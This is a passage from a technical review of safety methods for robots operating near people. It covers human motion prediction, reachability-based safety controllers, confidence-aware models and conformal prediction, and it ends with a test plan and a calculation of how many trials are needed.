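*How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?* (2016) found that walkers finished adjusting their paths well before they reached the crossing point. They did not adjust if they were already on course to clear the robot by more than a metre.

The robot's own action $u_R$ therefore belongs in the likelihood, which becomes $P(u \mid x, g, u_R)$. Suppose a robot car is waiting to enter a roundabout while another driver approaches, who will either leave at the next exit or stay on. Drivers who are leaving slow down 80% of the time, whatever the robot does. Drivers who are staying slow down 10% of the time if the entrance is clear, but 80% of the time if a car edges out in front of them. The robot edges out and the driver slows down. A model that leaves out the robot's action compares 80% with 10%, and raises the belief that the driver is leaving from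 0.5 to 0.89. The full likelihood compares 80% with 80%, so the belief stays at 0.5. A robot using the first model may pull out in front of a driver who is staying on and slowed down only because the robot edged out.

Ignoring reactions also distorts what a robot learns about preferences. *Diversity in Action* (2020) simulated two interacting agents 2,000 times, then inferred their preferences with a method that treats other agents as obstacles that don't react. For one agent, the true weights were 0.40, 1.50 and 2.50, but the method estimated about 0.25, 1.03 and 1.95. These estimates are 38%, 31% and 22% too low, so the method also got the weights' relative importance wrong. A lower beta can't explain these errors, because it would shrink all three weights by the same factor.

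How much the robot learns depends on what it does. *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Hsu and Lee, 2018) gives the example of a robot car trying to change lanes in front of another driver. If the car waits, the driver keeps the same speed and the robot learns nothing. If it starts to move over, a cautious driver slows down and an aggressive one may speed up. If it starts to move over when the cars are very close, the driver has no time to react.

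The prediction now depends on the robot's plan, which depends on the prediction. Kedia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *InteRACT*, call this a chicken-or-egg problem. They had few recordings of people working with robots, so they first trained their predictor on data from pairs of people and then adjusted it with those recordings.

### The set a safety controller guards

A *safety controller* lets the robot's ordinary planner run until the robot is about to enter the *backward reachable set*, and then overrides the planner. This set contains every state from which a person using the allowed actions could cause a collision within a chosen time, however well the robot responded.

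Let $c(x)$ be the clearance between the robot and the person in the joint state $x$, with zero or less meaning a collision. The program starts from $V_0(x) = c(x)$ and works backwards:

$$V_{k+1}(x) = \min\Big\{\, c(x),\; \max_{u_R}\, \min_{u \in \mathcal{U}} V_k\big(f(x,u_R,u)\big) \Big\}$$

The calculation assumes that the robot takes its best action and the human responds with the worst action in the allowed set $\mathcal{U}$. A state belongs to the backward set if $V_k(x)$ is zero or less. At the edge of the set, the safety controller applies the robot action that achieves the maximum.

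Suppose a robot car follows another car, both at 20 metres per second. The robot can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. The driver ahead can brake at 8 metres per second squared and stop in 25 metres. Ignoring reaction time, every gap of up to 15 metres is in the backward set.

A belief shrinks the set by removing actions from $\mathcal{U}$. Suppose the robot's belief rules out braking harder than 6 metres per second squared. Under that belief, the driver ahead needs at least 33 metres to stop, so the set now ends at a gap of 6.7 metres and the robot may follow at 10 metres. If the driver then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the robot hits the other car at about 7 metres per second, even if it brakes fully from the same instant. A faster belief update would not help, because by then no robot action could prevent the collision.

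Any useful reduction carries this risk. A smaller set helps only when the robot enters states that the full set would have forbidden, and in each of those states some physically possible human action leads to a collision.

### Who leads, and does the model fit?

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses a belief about two hidden variables to shrink the backward set. The first is whether the driver is a *leader*, who chooses a path and expects the robot to adapt, or a *follower*, who adapts to the robot's path. The second is beta, which here measures how well this leader-follower game describes the driver.

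Their model gives probabilities to whole two-second sequences of acceleration and steering, $\mathbf{u}$:

$$P(\mathbf{u} \mid x,\mathbf{u}_R;\beta) \propto \begin{cases} e^{\beta R(x,\mathbf{u},\mathbf{u}_R)} & \text{follower}\\[2pt] e^{\beta R(x,\mathbf{u},\mathbf{u}_R^*(\mathbf{u}))} & \text{leader}\end{cases}$$

Here $R$ is the driver's total reward, which covers speed, comfort, staying on course, progress and avoiding collisions. Tian and colleagues learned its weights from recorded driving. $\mathbf{u}_R^*(\mathbf{u})$ is the robot's best response to the driver's sequence $\mathbf{u}$. The robot keeps a joint belief over the six combinations of two roles and three betas (0.1, 1 and 20).

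The robot averages the six forecasts and discards every sequence with a probability of 0.001 or less. The allowed actions then range from the lowest to the highest acceleration and steering in the remaining sequences. If the driver's behavior stops fitting the game in either role, the belief moves to the lowest beta, the sequences become almost equally probable, and the range widens until the controller guards the full backward set again.

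For this fallback to work, the threshold should be lower than the probability each sequence would have if all were equally likely, as Bajcsy notes in a longer account of the work. A threshold of 0.001 therefore requires a list of fewer than 1,000 sequences. The list must also include the driver's most extreme maneuvers, because the range can't extend beyond what is on it.

Tian and colleagues simulated merging into a roundabout and changing lanes on a highway, with 20 runs for each type of driver. The override rate measures how often the safety controller took over from the planner.

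| Scenario and simulated driver | Override rate, full set | Override rate, belief-dependent set | Gain in the robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout, follows the game | 23.3 | 4.7 | 27.8% |
| Roundabout, follows it imperfectly | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18.3% |
| Roundabout, distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.1% |
| Highway, follows the game | 28.3 | 9.2 | 24.3% |
| Highway, follows it imperfectly | 43.2 | 17.4 | 14.8% |
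| Highway, distracted | 64.8 | 62.3 | 0.1% |

No run in the table ended in a collision. The distracted driver held the same acceleration and steering whatever the robot did. With that driver, the controller intervened almost as often as one that guarded against the full set. The fallback should behave this way, but 40 runs with distracted drivers are too few to establish a low collision rate. A true rate of 7% would produce no collisions in 40 runs about one time in twenty.

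Two further tests removed one hidden variable each. Without beta, the robot relied entirely on the game model, and it collided with the distracted driver in 25% of the roundabout runs. Its override rate was only 11.3, because the set it guarded against left out what the driver was doing. With beta but without the game model, the robot assumed drivers ignored it. It never collided, but beta fell when a driver made room for it, because the model did not account for that behavior. The override rate was 24.7, about the same as with the full set. Beta thus kept the robot safe when the model was wrong, and the game model let the robot use other drivers' cooperation.

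Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded encounters between pairs of real cars, treating one car in each pair as the robot. The belief-dependent set was significantly smaller than the full one, and the recorded drivers entered it significantly less often. In some encounters they still entered even the smallest set the method could produce, which Tian and colleagues computed from what the other driver was about to do. People evidently accept situations in which a collision would be possible if the other driver behaved badly enough. The replay shows that the smaller set is closer to normal driving, but it can't show whether the controller prevents crashes, because the recorded cars did not respond to it.

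### Adding confidence to an existing predictor

Tian and colleagues computed backward sets in advance and looked up the one that matched the current range of actions. Nakamura and Bansal object that a modern predictor's output also depends on factors such as road markings and other traffic, so the set found in a fixed collection will often be much too large. Their DeepReach network avoids this problem because the car can query it for a new set whenever the car's confidence changes, which keeps the safety guarantee up to date.

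They added the confidence estimate to Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts a driver's actions from the road map and the recent movement of nearby cars. Trajectron++ outputs a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, which the confidence estimate changes to

$$u \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu,\; \tfrac{1}{\beta}\Sigma\big)$$

A beta of 1 leaves the prediction unchanged. At the lowest value, 0.03, the range of each control is 5.8 times as wide. As with the Boltzmann model, lowering beta widens the prediction without moving its center.

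In one of the two traffic scenes, a driver failed to yield at a stop sign while the surrounding cars stayed still. Trajectron++ uses the movement of nearby cars, and it predicted that the driver would stay still too. The simulated autonomous car was approaching at 21 metres per second and could brake at 10 metres per second squared, so it needed 22 metres to stop. It detected the danger 47.8 metres before the stop line with the confidence estimate, but only 5.8 metres before the line without the estimate, which was too late to stop.

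The car's confidence in the predictor fell equally fast at every lower limit on beta that Nakamura and Bansal tried, but it took longer to recover when the limit was higher.

Nakamura and Bansal use forward sets, which do not account for the autonomous car's ability to respond later. The car's only safety response is to brake when its path crosses the set. They left two-way interaction to future work.

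### Putting the belief inside the safety calculation

Both systems use the current belief to choose a range of actions for the next few seconds, without predicting how the belief will change in that time. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) accounts for those changes by computing the backward set over the joint state of positions and belief, $z = (x,b)$, as time-to-learn analysis does.

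In their main example, an autonomous vehicle doesn't know whether someone crossing the road is on foot or riding a Segway. A pedestrian can move across the road at up to 2 metres per second in either direction, and a rider at up to 8 metres per second in one direction. If $\mathcal{U}_\theta$ contains the actions available to type $\theta$, the controller guards against

$$\mathcal{U}(x,b) = \bigcup_{\theta:\; b(\theta)\,\ge\, p_{\min}} \mathcal{U}_\theta(x)$$

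With $p_{\min} = 0.2$, the controller stops guarding against a fast crossing once the belief in a rider falls below 20%. The calculation also includes how each imagined action would change the belief, so it accounts for a rider becoming plausible again. The vehicle can also steer so that the person has to reveal which type they are.

The guarantee holds only if the person never takes an action that is possible only for types whose probability is currently below the threshold. Hu and colleagues call this assumption the *inference hypothesis*. They ran each controller 1,000 times on a small version of the problem that they could solve accurately on a grid. They then violated the hypothesis by letting the person act as a type with a probability as low as 0.05.

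| What the controller guards against | Failures, hypothesis true | Failures, hypothesis broken | Average time, hypothesis true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most probable type | 11% | 16.4% | 4.5 s |
| Types above the threshold now | 3.1% | 3.7% | 5.2 s |
| Types above the threshold, including future changes in the belief | 0% | 3.3% | 4.7 s |
| All types | 0% | 0% | 6.3 s |

When the hypothesis held, accounting for future changes in the belief made the vehicle safer and faster than using only the current belief. Most of the safety advantage disappeared when the hypothesis did not hold.

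Departures from the hypothesis did more harm in an 18-dimensional version with nine possible goals, which required a neural network to approximate the solution. The belief-based vehicle failed in 5.7% of runs against an adversary that kept to the hypothesis and in 36.4% against an unrestricted one. Against the unrestricted adversary, the controller that guarded against all types failed in 8.1% of runs, but it either failed or ran out of time in 84%. When the simulated person walked to a random goal with some noise, the belief-based vehicle failed in 0.5% of runs.

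*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) combines this approach with a predictor that takes the robot's plan as an input. In the paper's simulation, a robot arm and a person reach for mugs and bottles on a table. The person switches to the other kind of object if the robot seems to be reaching for the same kind. The robot finished in 1.9 seconds on average and collided in 1.9% of 1,000 runs. With a predictor that did not use the robot's plan, it took 2.5 seconds on average and collided in 1.5% of runs.

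Pandya and colleagues then tested the controller with people the predictor had not been trained on. The collision rate was 1.8% with someone who never gave way and 3.8% with someone who always went for the object they thought the robot wanted. They suggest that the stubborn person caused no extra collisions because the controller guarded against every sufficiently likely action, including not giving way.

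### Marking out where the belief can be trusted

In 2026, Hu returned to the 18-dimensional vehicle problem without assuming that the inference hypothesis holds. Hu aimed to certify how often the controller, a "belief-space safety filter," keeps the vehicle and the person safe despite errors in the inference and the neural network.

Hu trained a classifier on a million simulated starting states to predict whether the person's actions from a given state will stay within the set the controller guards against throughout the encounter. The *trusted inference region* contains the starting states that the classifier accepts and the controller rates as safe. In a separate test, the classifier rejected 4.67% of states and misclassified 0.92%.

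The verification consists of simulating $N$ encounters from random starting states in the region and counting the failures, $k$. A failure is a collision or leaving the road within 10 seconds. The certificate then gives a failure rate $q$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\,q^i(1-q)^{N-i} \le 10^{-5}$$

In words, if the true failure rate were $q$, there would be at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing so few failures. Hu compared this with verifying every starting state the controller rates as safe:

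| | All states rated safe | Trusted region only |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 20,000 runs | 438 | 107 |
| Failures with wrong inference | 338 | 101 |
| Certified safety rate | 97.34% | 99.21% |

Wrong inference occurred in 475 of the runs in the first column, and 71% of those ended in failure, compared with 0.5% of the other runs. Wrong inference was therefore by far the greatest danger. The classifier screened out most of the encounters in which it led to a failure, but it still accounted for 94% of the failures in the trusted region.

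A designer could instead make the controller stricter everywhere. This raised the certified rate for all states to 98.7%, but matching the trusted region's rate this way required rejecting many more starting states.

The vehicle checks only once, at the start of an encounter, whether it is in the trusted region, though Hu notes that it could repeat the check. If the state is outside the region, the vehicle either does not use the controller, for instance by handing over to a human driver, or switches to a more conservative controller certified for that state.

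The certificate applies only to one fixed simulated opponent, trained to cause failures. Hu expects less hostile people to cause fewer failures, which is plausible but not proved. The certified failure rate, at most about 1 in 127 encounters, is an average over starting states, so the failures could be concentrated in a few situations. The proof also assumes that the controller's interventions do not change the distribution of encounters. These controllers are meant for situations where people respond strongly to the robot, and Hu acknowledges that the assumption may fail there.

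### What protects the person when the belief is wrong

In the earlier example, a robot car follows 10 metres behind a driver who unexpectedly brakes as hard as possible. With Tian and colleagues' method, the driver's braking lowers beta, and the backward set grows from 6.7 metres to its full 15. The safety controller then brakes fully, but the robot is already inside the enlarged set and the cars collide. The fallback protects people only if the mismatch shows while the robot is still outside the full set. In the simulations, the robot had a good chance of detecting the mismatch that early because the distracted drivers ignored the robot from the beginning.

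Nakamura and Bansal's confidence estimate has the same timing problem, and even its widest range doesn't cover everything a driver could do. The person's safety depends on a larger forecast and on the car braking early enough.

Hu's controller anticipates ordinary changes in the belief, but it does not protect against an action it currently excludes. The main protection comes before the encounter, when the classifier rejects situations in which the inference is likely to fail. If the classifier wrongly accepts one, nothing in the basic method detects the error later.

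A robot could use both kinds of protection, with a check like Hu's before the encounter and a confidence estimate like Tian and colleagues' during it. Pandya and colleagues propose a similar combination, in which the robot switches to a worst-case controller when its predictions are poor. A designer would still have to decide how far into the full backward set the robot may go while it trusts its belief. In the example, following at 14 metres instead of 10 would reduce the worst-case impact speed from about 7 metres per second to about 3.

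## Checking and widening predictions from observed errors

All the methods so far rely on assumptions about how people choose their actions or how fast they can move. A designer can check the predictions by comparing them with where people went. A robot can make the same comparison as it runs, and enlarge its predicted regions when they turn out too small.

### Measuring coverage

*Coverage* is how often the person ends up inside the region the robot predicted. To get a region from a Bayesian forecast, the designer can sort the grid cells from most to least probable and add them in that order until they hold 95% of the probability. If the forecast is right, the person will be inside the region about 95% of the time.

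The test needs held-out walks, which are recordings the designer did not use to choose the goals, the noise or the forgetting rate. For each walk, the designer pauses the recording, has the program predict the person's position one, two and three seconds later, and checks whether each predicted region contains the true position. Results for different forecast times are best kept separate, because a model can do well at short range and badly further ahead. For instance, when someone walks midway between the two listed goals, the 95% region contains their next step but not their position ten steps later.

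A designer should also report the size of the regions, since the full reachable set has perfect coverage but may leave the robot nowhere to go.

Good average coverage can hide complete failure in a rare situation. Suppose 4% of visitors walk to the unlisted vending machine, and the robot's regions miss all of them but contain 99% of everyone else. Overall coverage is then 95%, the designer's target. A set of 200 held-out walks would include only about eight of these visitors.

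### Sizing the region from past errors

*Conformal prediction* uses held-out errors to set the size of the region, without relying on the model's own probabilities. Suppose a designer has recorded one walk by each of 200 people. The program predicts where each person will be two seconds later, and the designer measures how far off each prediction was. The 191st smallest of these distances becomes the radius of a circle around every new prediction. If that distance is 0.8 metres, the robot assumes that the next person will be within 0.8 metres of the predicted position.

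The general rule, as Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, state it, is to take the $p$th smallest of $k$ errors, where

$$p = \lceil (k+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and $\alpha$ is the share of misses the designer will accept. With 200 errors and $\alpha = 0.05$, this gives 201 × 0.95 = 190.95, rounded up to 191.

The rule works because the next person's error, if it comes from the same source as the other 200, is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. The person is inside the circle if their error is among the 191 smallest, which has a probability of 191/201, or 95.02%. A poor predictor makes larger errors and so gets a larger circle, but the probability that the circle contains the person is the same.

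The 95% coverage is an average over all the sets of 200 walks the designer might have recorded. For any one set, the true coverage typically differs from 95% by about 1.5 percentage points.

A circle around a single point fits poorly when the belief is split between two goals. The designer can instead define the error as the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the person's true position. The 191st smallest error from the held-out walks then sets a probability cutoff, and the region contains every cell at or above it. This region keeps the shape of the forecast. Unlike tempering, this procedure leaves the belief unchanged.

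Conformal prediction does not solve the problem of rare situations. In the example, the circle leaves out the nine largest of the 200 errors. If eight of those errors came from the people who went to the vending machine, the robot will keep mispredicting where such people go, even though the 95% guarantee still holds.

### Covering a whole path

Lindemann and colleagues cover every moment of a path by dividing the accepted miss rate by the number of time steps. With 5% divided over 20 steps, each step may miss only 0.25% of the time. They had 2,000 held-out walks, so the radius at each step was the 1,996th smallest error. This method needs at least 399 walks to reach the required 99.75% coverage at each step. With 200 walks, even using the largest error as the radius guarantees only 99.5%.

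They tested the regions on simulated scenes with three pedestrians, whose positions a neural network predicted up to 2.5 seconds ahead. In 498 of 500 test scenes, all three people stayed inside their regions at every step. The guarantee required only 475, so the regions were larger than necessary. This happened because the method divides the allowed misses between steps.

In a driving simulator, Lindemann and colleagues then had a car cross an intersection with four pedestrians. The car came too close to a pedestrian in 1 of 100 runs, within the 5 that the guarantee allowed. To make the planner work, they made two changes that their proof doesn't cover. They used the smallest radius they had found for each forecast distance, and they let the planner enter the regions, with a penalty, when it had no other solution.

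### When the robot changes how people walk

The counting argument requires the errors to be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Errors from 200 people, recorded under the conditions in which the robot will operate, may come close to this. Errors from 200 consecutive moments of one person's walk do not, because neighboring errors tend to be alike.

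A robot can break exchangeability by using the regions. Suppose the designer records 200 walks while the robot stays 2 metres away from everyone. People ignore it, so the errors and the regions are small. With these small regions, the planner finds room to pass people at 1 metre. People then stop or step aside, which nobody did in the recordings, and the errors grow. Recording new walks would give new regions, but these would change the robot's plans again.

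Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's actions don't affect how people walk. They argue this is approximately true of a car that drives conservatively. In their tests it was exactly true, because the simulated pedestrians followed paths generated in advance. If the assumption is slightly wrong, they suggest widening the regions to cover every distribution of walks within a chosen distance of the recorded one. The designer then has to guess how far people's behavior will shift. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) describes another approach, which alternates between planning the robot's path and recalibrating the regions for that path.

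### Adjusting the region as errors arrive

*Adaptive conformal prediction* doesn't need exchangeability, because it keeps correcting the region while the robot runs. In its simplest form, the program updates the radius $r$ after each prediction it can check:

$$r_{t+1} = r_t + \kappa\,(e_t - \alpha)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the person was outside the region and 0 if they were inside, and $\kappa$ is the step size. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\kappa = 20$ centimetres, each miss adds 19 centimetres to the radius and each hit removes 1 centimetre. The radius stays level when there are 19 hits for every miss, which is 95% coverage.

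Adding up $T$ updates gives the guarantee:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t = \alpha + \frac{r_{T+1}-r_1}{\kappa T}$$

The left side is the share of misses. If prediction errors have an upper limit, the radius can't grow forever, so the last term shrinks towards zero as $T$ increases. The share of misses therefore approaches $\alpha$, however people behave.

This guarantee applies to the long-run average, so we can infer little from it about the next encounter. Suppose the radius is 0.5 metres when a person turns unexpectedly, and the predictions are suddenly off by 1.2 metres. The program misses four times in a row before the radius reaches 1.26 metres. At two updates a second, the region is too small for two seconds, which could be when the robot passes the person. The next 76 predictions are hits, and the radius returns to 0.5 metres. The program has then missed exactly 5% of the 80 predictions,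 which matches the guarantee.

The program also detects misses late. It can't check a two-second prediction until two seconds after making it, so the radius always reflects how accurate the robot's predictions were some time ago.

Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, brought the adaptive method to motion planning, partly because a pedestrian may stop when a robot comes too close. Their version adjusts the accepted share of misses instead of the radius, then picks the matching error from a sorted list of recent ones. They prove that average coverage over $T$ updates falls short of the target by at most

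$$\frac{\alpha_0+\kappa}{\kappa T}$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the initial setting and $\kappa$ is now a step size for the accepted share. If $\alpha_0$ and $\kappa$ are both 0.05, the shortfall can be 10 percentage points after 20 updates and 1 point after 200. With a step size of 0.005, it takes 1,100 updates to get within 1 point, or about nine minutes at two updates a second. Someone crossing a room may be in view for only ten seconds.

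The proof covers only predictions one step ahead, and the resulting safety guarantee assumes that the planner always finds a path. It often didn't in Dixit and colleagues' simulation of a drone dodging a frisbee. With a 5% target, the planner found a path in 80.9% of 1,000 runs, compared with 97.6% when it used a standard Gaussian estimate of the error. In all the runs where it found a path, the drone avoided the frisbee, and it passed closer to the frisbee than with the Gaussian estimate. Dixit and colleagues attribute the failures to sudden changes in the size of the regions when the step size is too large. A frisbee also doesn't react to the drone, so the test doesn't show how well the method works around a person who does.

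### Adaptive regions in crowds

Recent work has applied the adaptive method to simulated crowds. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, trained a robot by reinforcement learning to cross a 12-by-12-metre area with 20 people. Their program keeps a separate radius for each person and each prediction step. It runs several step sizes at once and favors those that have worked best recently. They tested three versions of the robot for 1,250 episodes in each type of crowd. These are the collision rates:

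| How the robot uses the regions | Crowd like the one in training | A fifth of people may walk at up to 2 m/s | People walk in groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 7.3% | 25.8% | 28.9% |
| As an input | 5.9% | 23.0% | 16.9% |
| As an input, with a limit on how far it enters them | 2.9% | 12.8% | 5.7% |

Giving the robot the predicted regions helped only a little with fast walkers until training also limited how far it could enter them. That limit also applies to a margin around people's current positions, so the improvement doesn't come from the regions alone. Even the best version collided more than four times as often among fast walkers as in the familiar crowd.

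Li and colleagues measured the coverage of such regions directly. They also replaced the circles with ellipses, which stretch in the directions where the predictor has recently made its largest errors. In one test, 11 or 12 people crossed the robot's route at about 1.8 metres per second, much faster than in training. The target was 90% coverage. For predictions one step ahead, they found:

| Time step | Coverage, circles | Average area, circles | Coverage, ellipses | Average area, ellipses |
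|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 0.10 m² | 88% | 0.09 m² |
| 40 | 52% | 1.07 m² | 74% | 0.56 m² |
| 80 | 91% | 2.06 m² | 90% | 0.45 m² |

The circles eventually reached the target, but halfway through they missed almost half the people. Li and colleagues limit the size of the regions so that the robot still has room to move, and they point out that the guarantee no longer holds with that limit. Ellipses were smaller and more accurate on average, and with the same training method they reduced the collision rate from 25.5% to 21.4%.

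Without a limit, the regions can grow until the robot is stuck. In the version that adjusts the accepted share of misses, that share can fall to zero after enough misses, and the region then becomes infinitely large. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened repeatedly when people's behavior shifted. In a simulated crowd of eight, a planner that had to stay out of these regions reached its goal in 20% of runs. With the paper's own update rule and planner, the robot reached the goal in every run and took about half as long.

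The CoCoNav planner tries to avoid the regions when planning a path, then checks the path against them before the robot moves. If the path fails, the planner checks a short list of alternatives, such as slowing down, and brakes if none of them passes. It also records every moment when even braking fails the check. Guo and colleagues prove a limit on how often the robot comes too close to someone. That limit includes the share of these moments, so it is useful only if they are rare.

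In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) apply the same idea to learned world models instead of models of people. These world models predict the results of a robot's own actions. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee.

### Ranking failures by their effect on the robot

Coverage counts every miss equally, whether the person was in front of the robot or walking away behind it. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, rank prediction failures by how much they worsened the robot's decision. After an encounter, their program looks at what people actually did and asks how good the robot's action $a_{\text{taken}}$ was compared with the best one available:

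$$\text{regret} = \max_{a} P(a \mid \text{what people did}) - P(a_{\text{taken}} \mid \text{what people did})$$

For a planner with a reward function, $P$ has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann model, applied to the robot's own actions. Regret is zero if the robot chose the best action despite a wrong prediction.

Measuring regret in terms of probability puts different situations on a common scale. In one simulated scene, a robot car wrongly predicted that a stopped truck would drive off, and crashed. In another, it swerved sharply to avoid traffic. The car's reward fell short of the best action's by almost the same amount in both scenes, 11.4 for the crash and 11.7 for the swerve, but regret in terms of probability was 0.56 for the crash and 0.34 for the swerve.

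Nakamura and colleagues compared this measure with average prediction error on 96 simulated driving scenes. Only seven of the 20 scenes with the largest prediction errors were also among those with the highest regret. One scene had a high prediction error mainly because the robot kept mispredicting a distant car. A designer who looks only at prediction error could therefore work mostly on mistakes that make no difference.

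They then retrained the predictor on different sets of scenes and measured the collision cost in new high-regret scenes. The cost was 10.8 before retraining, 7.2 after retraining on 20 random scenes, 3.8 after retraining on the 20 scenes with the highest regret, and 1.2 after retraining on all 76 available scenes. This suggests that high-regret scenes are especially useful for training, but the test used only three held-out high-regret scenes.

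Regret also measures an action against what people happened to do, so a reckless plan can have low regret. For example, a robot may cut in front of someone who then turns away by chance. A coverage check may still reveal the failure, because the person ended up somewhere the robot had predicted was very unlikely.

### A test plan

Good results in ordinary conditions are weak evidence that a robot will do well in unusual ones. Katyal, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Intent-Aware Pedestrian Prediction for Adaptive Crowd Navigation*, found that a simulated robot had 5 collisions in 500 trials with familiar pedestrian motion and 70 with unfamiliar motion. A robot that switched to a cautious mode when its predictions failed had 40 collisions, but took almost 50% longer to reach its goal. Designers should therefore stage situations likely to make the predictor fail and report the results for each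 separately.

| Situation | What to measure | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted goal: the person walks between two listed goals, or slightly to one side of one | Coverage at each forecast time, and the belief in each goal | The belief approaches certainty while the person keeps leaving the predicted region |
| Unseen obstacle: the person walks around something the robot can't detect | Time until the forecast includes the detour, and the closest distance | The robot accepts a path across the detour before its forecast widens |
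| Change of goal: the person turns after walking straight for a long time | Time from the turn until the new goal is the most probable | The delay grows with the length of the walk before the turn, or exceeds the time the robot needs to stop |
| Reacting person: the same walk with the robot parked and with it moving | Coverage in each case, and how often the person makes way | Coverage drops when the robot moves, or people prevent the collisions by dodging |
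| Wrong prior: the true goal starts with a probability of 0.01 | Time until the belief reaches the level the planner needs, compared with the computed worst case | The robot commits to a path before the belief has recovered |

The designer can test four of these situations by replaying recorded walks around a simulated robot. Testing with a person who reacts to the robot requires a real robot or a simulation in which people respond. The designer should always count the runs in which the robot stopped or ran out of time as well, because a robot that never moves will pass most safety tests. The designer can then use regret to help decide which failures to fix first.

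### How many trials are enough

If each trial has a collision probability of $q$, the chance of seeing no collisions in $n$ independent trials is $(1-q)^n$. The usual convention is to rule out any rate for which this chance is below 5%. The highest rate that remains is

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

or roughly $3/n$ when $n$ is large.

| Trials without a collision | Highest collision rate still compatible |
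|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 48 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks. A robot with no collisions in that many trials could still have a true collision rate of about 6%. Supporting a rate of 1%, the same figure as their collision threshold, takes about 300 trials with no collisions, or about 470 with one.

Small tests can mislead. Guo and colleagues ran ten trials per setting in their main comparison, so their collision-free results are compatible with true collision rates of up to 26%. For the same planner in the same type of crowd, they report a collision rate of 10% in that comparison and 20% in another, a difference of one collision in ten trials. Lindemann and colleagues' single violation in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.7%, which barely supports their 5% guarantee.

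The formula assumes that the trials are independent. The 48 recorded walks came from only 16 people. If each person behaved the same way on every walk, the walks would count as only 16 trials, and a collision-free result would be compatible with a collision rate of 17%. Moments from a single walk are even less independent than separate walks by the same person.

Each situation in the test plan also needs its own 300 trials. If a designer divides 300 collision-free trials evenly between the five situations, the result supports a 1% rate only for that mixture, and the rate in any single situation could still be almost 5%. Simulation makes thousands of trials practical, but the resulting rate applies to the simulated people, so the designer still needs enough real trials to check that real people behave similarly. If a change to the predictor or the planner makes the robot move differently,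 the count has to start again, because people may respond differently.
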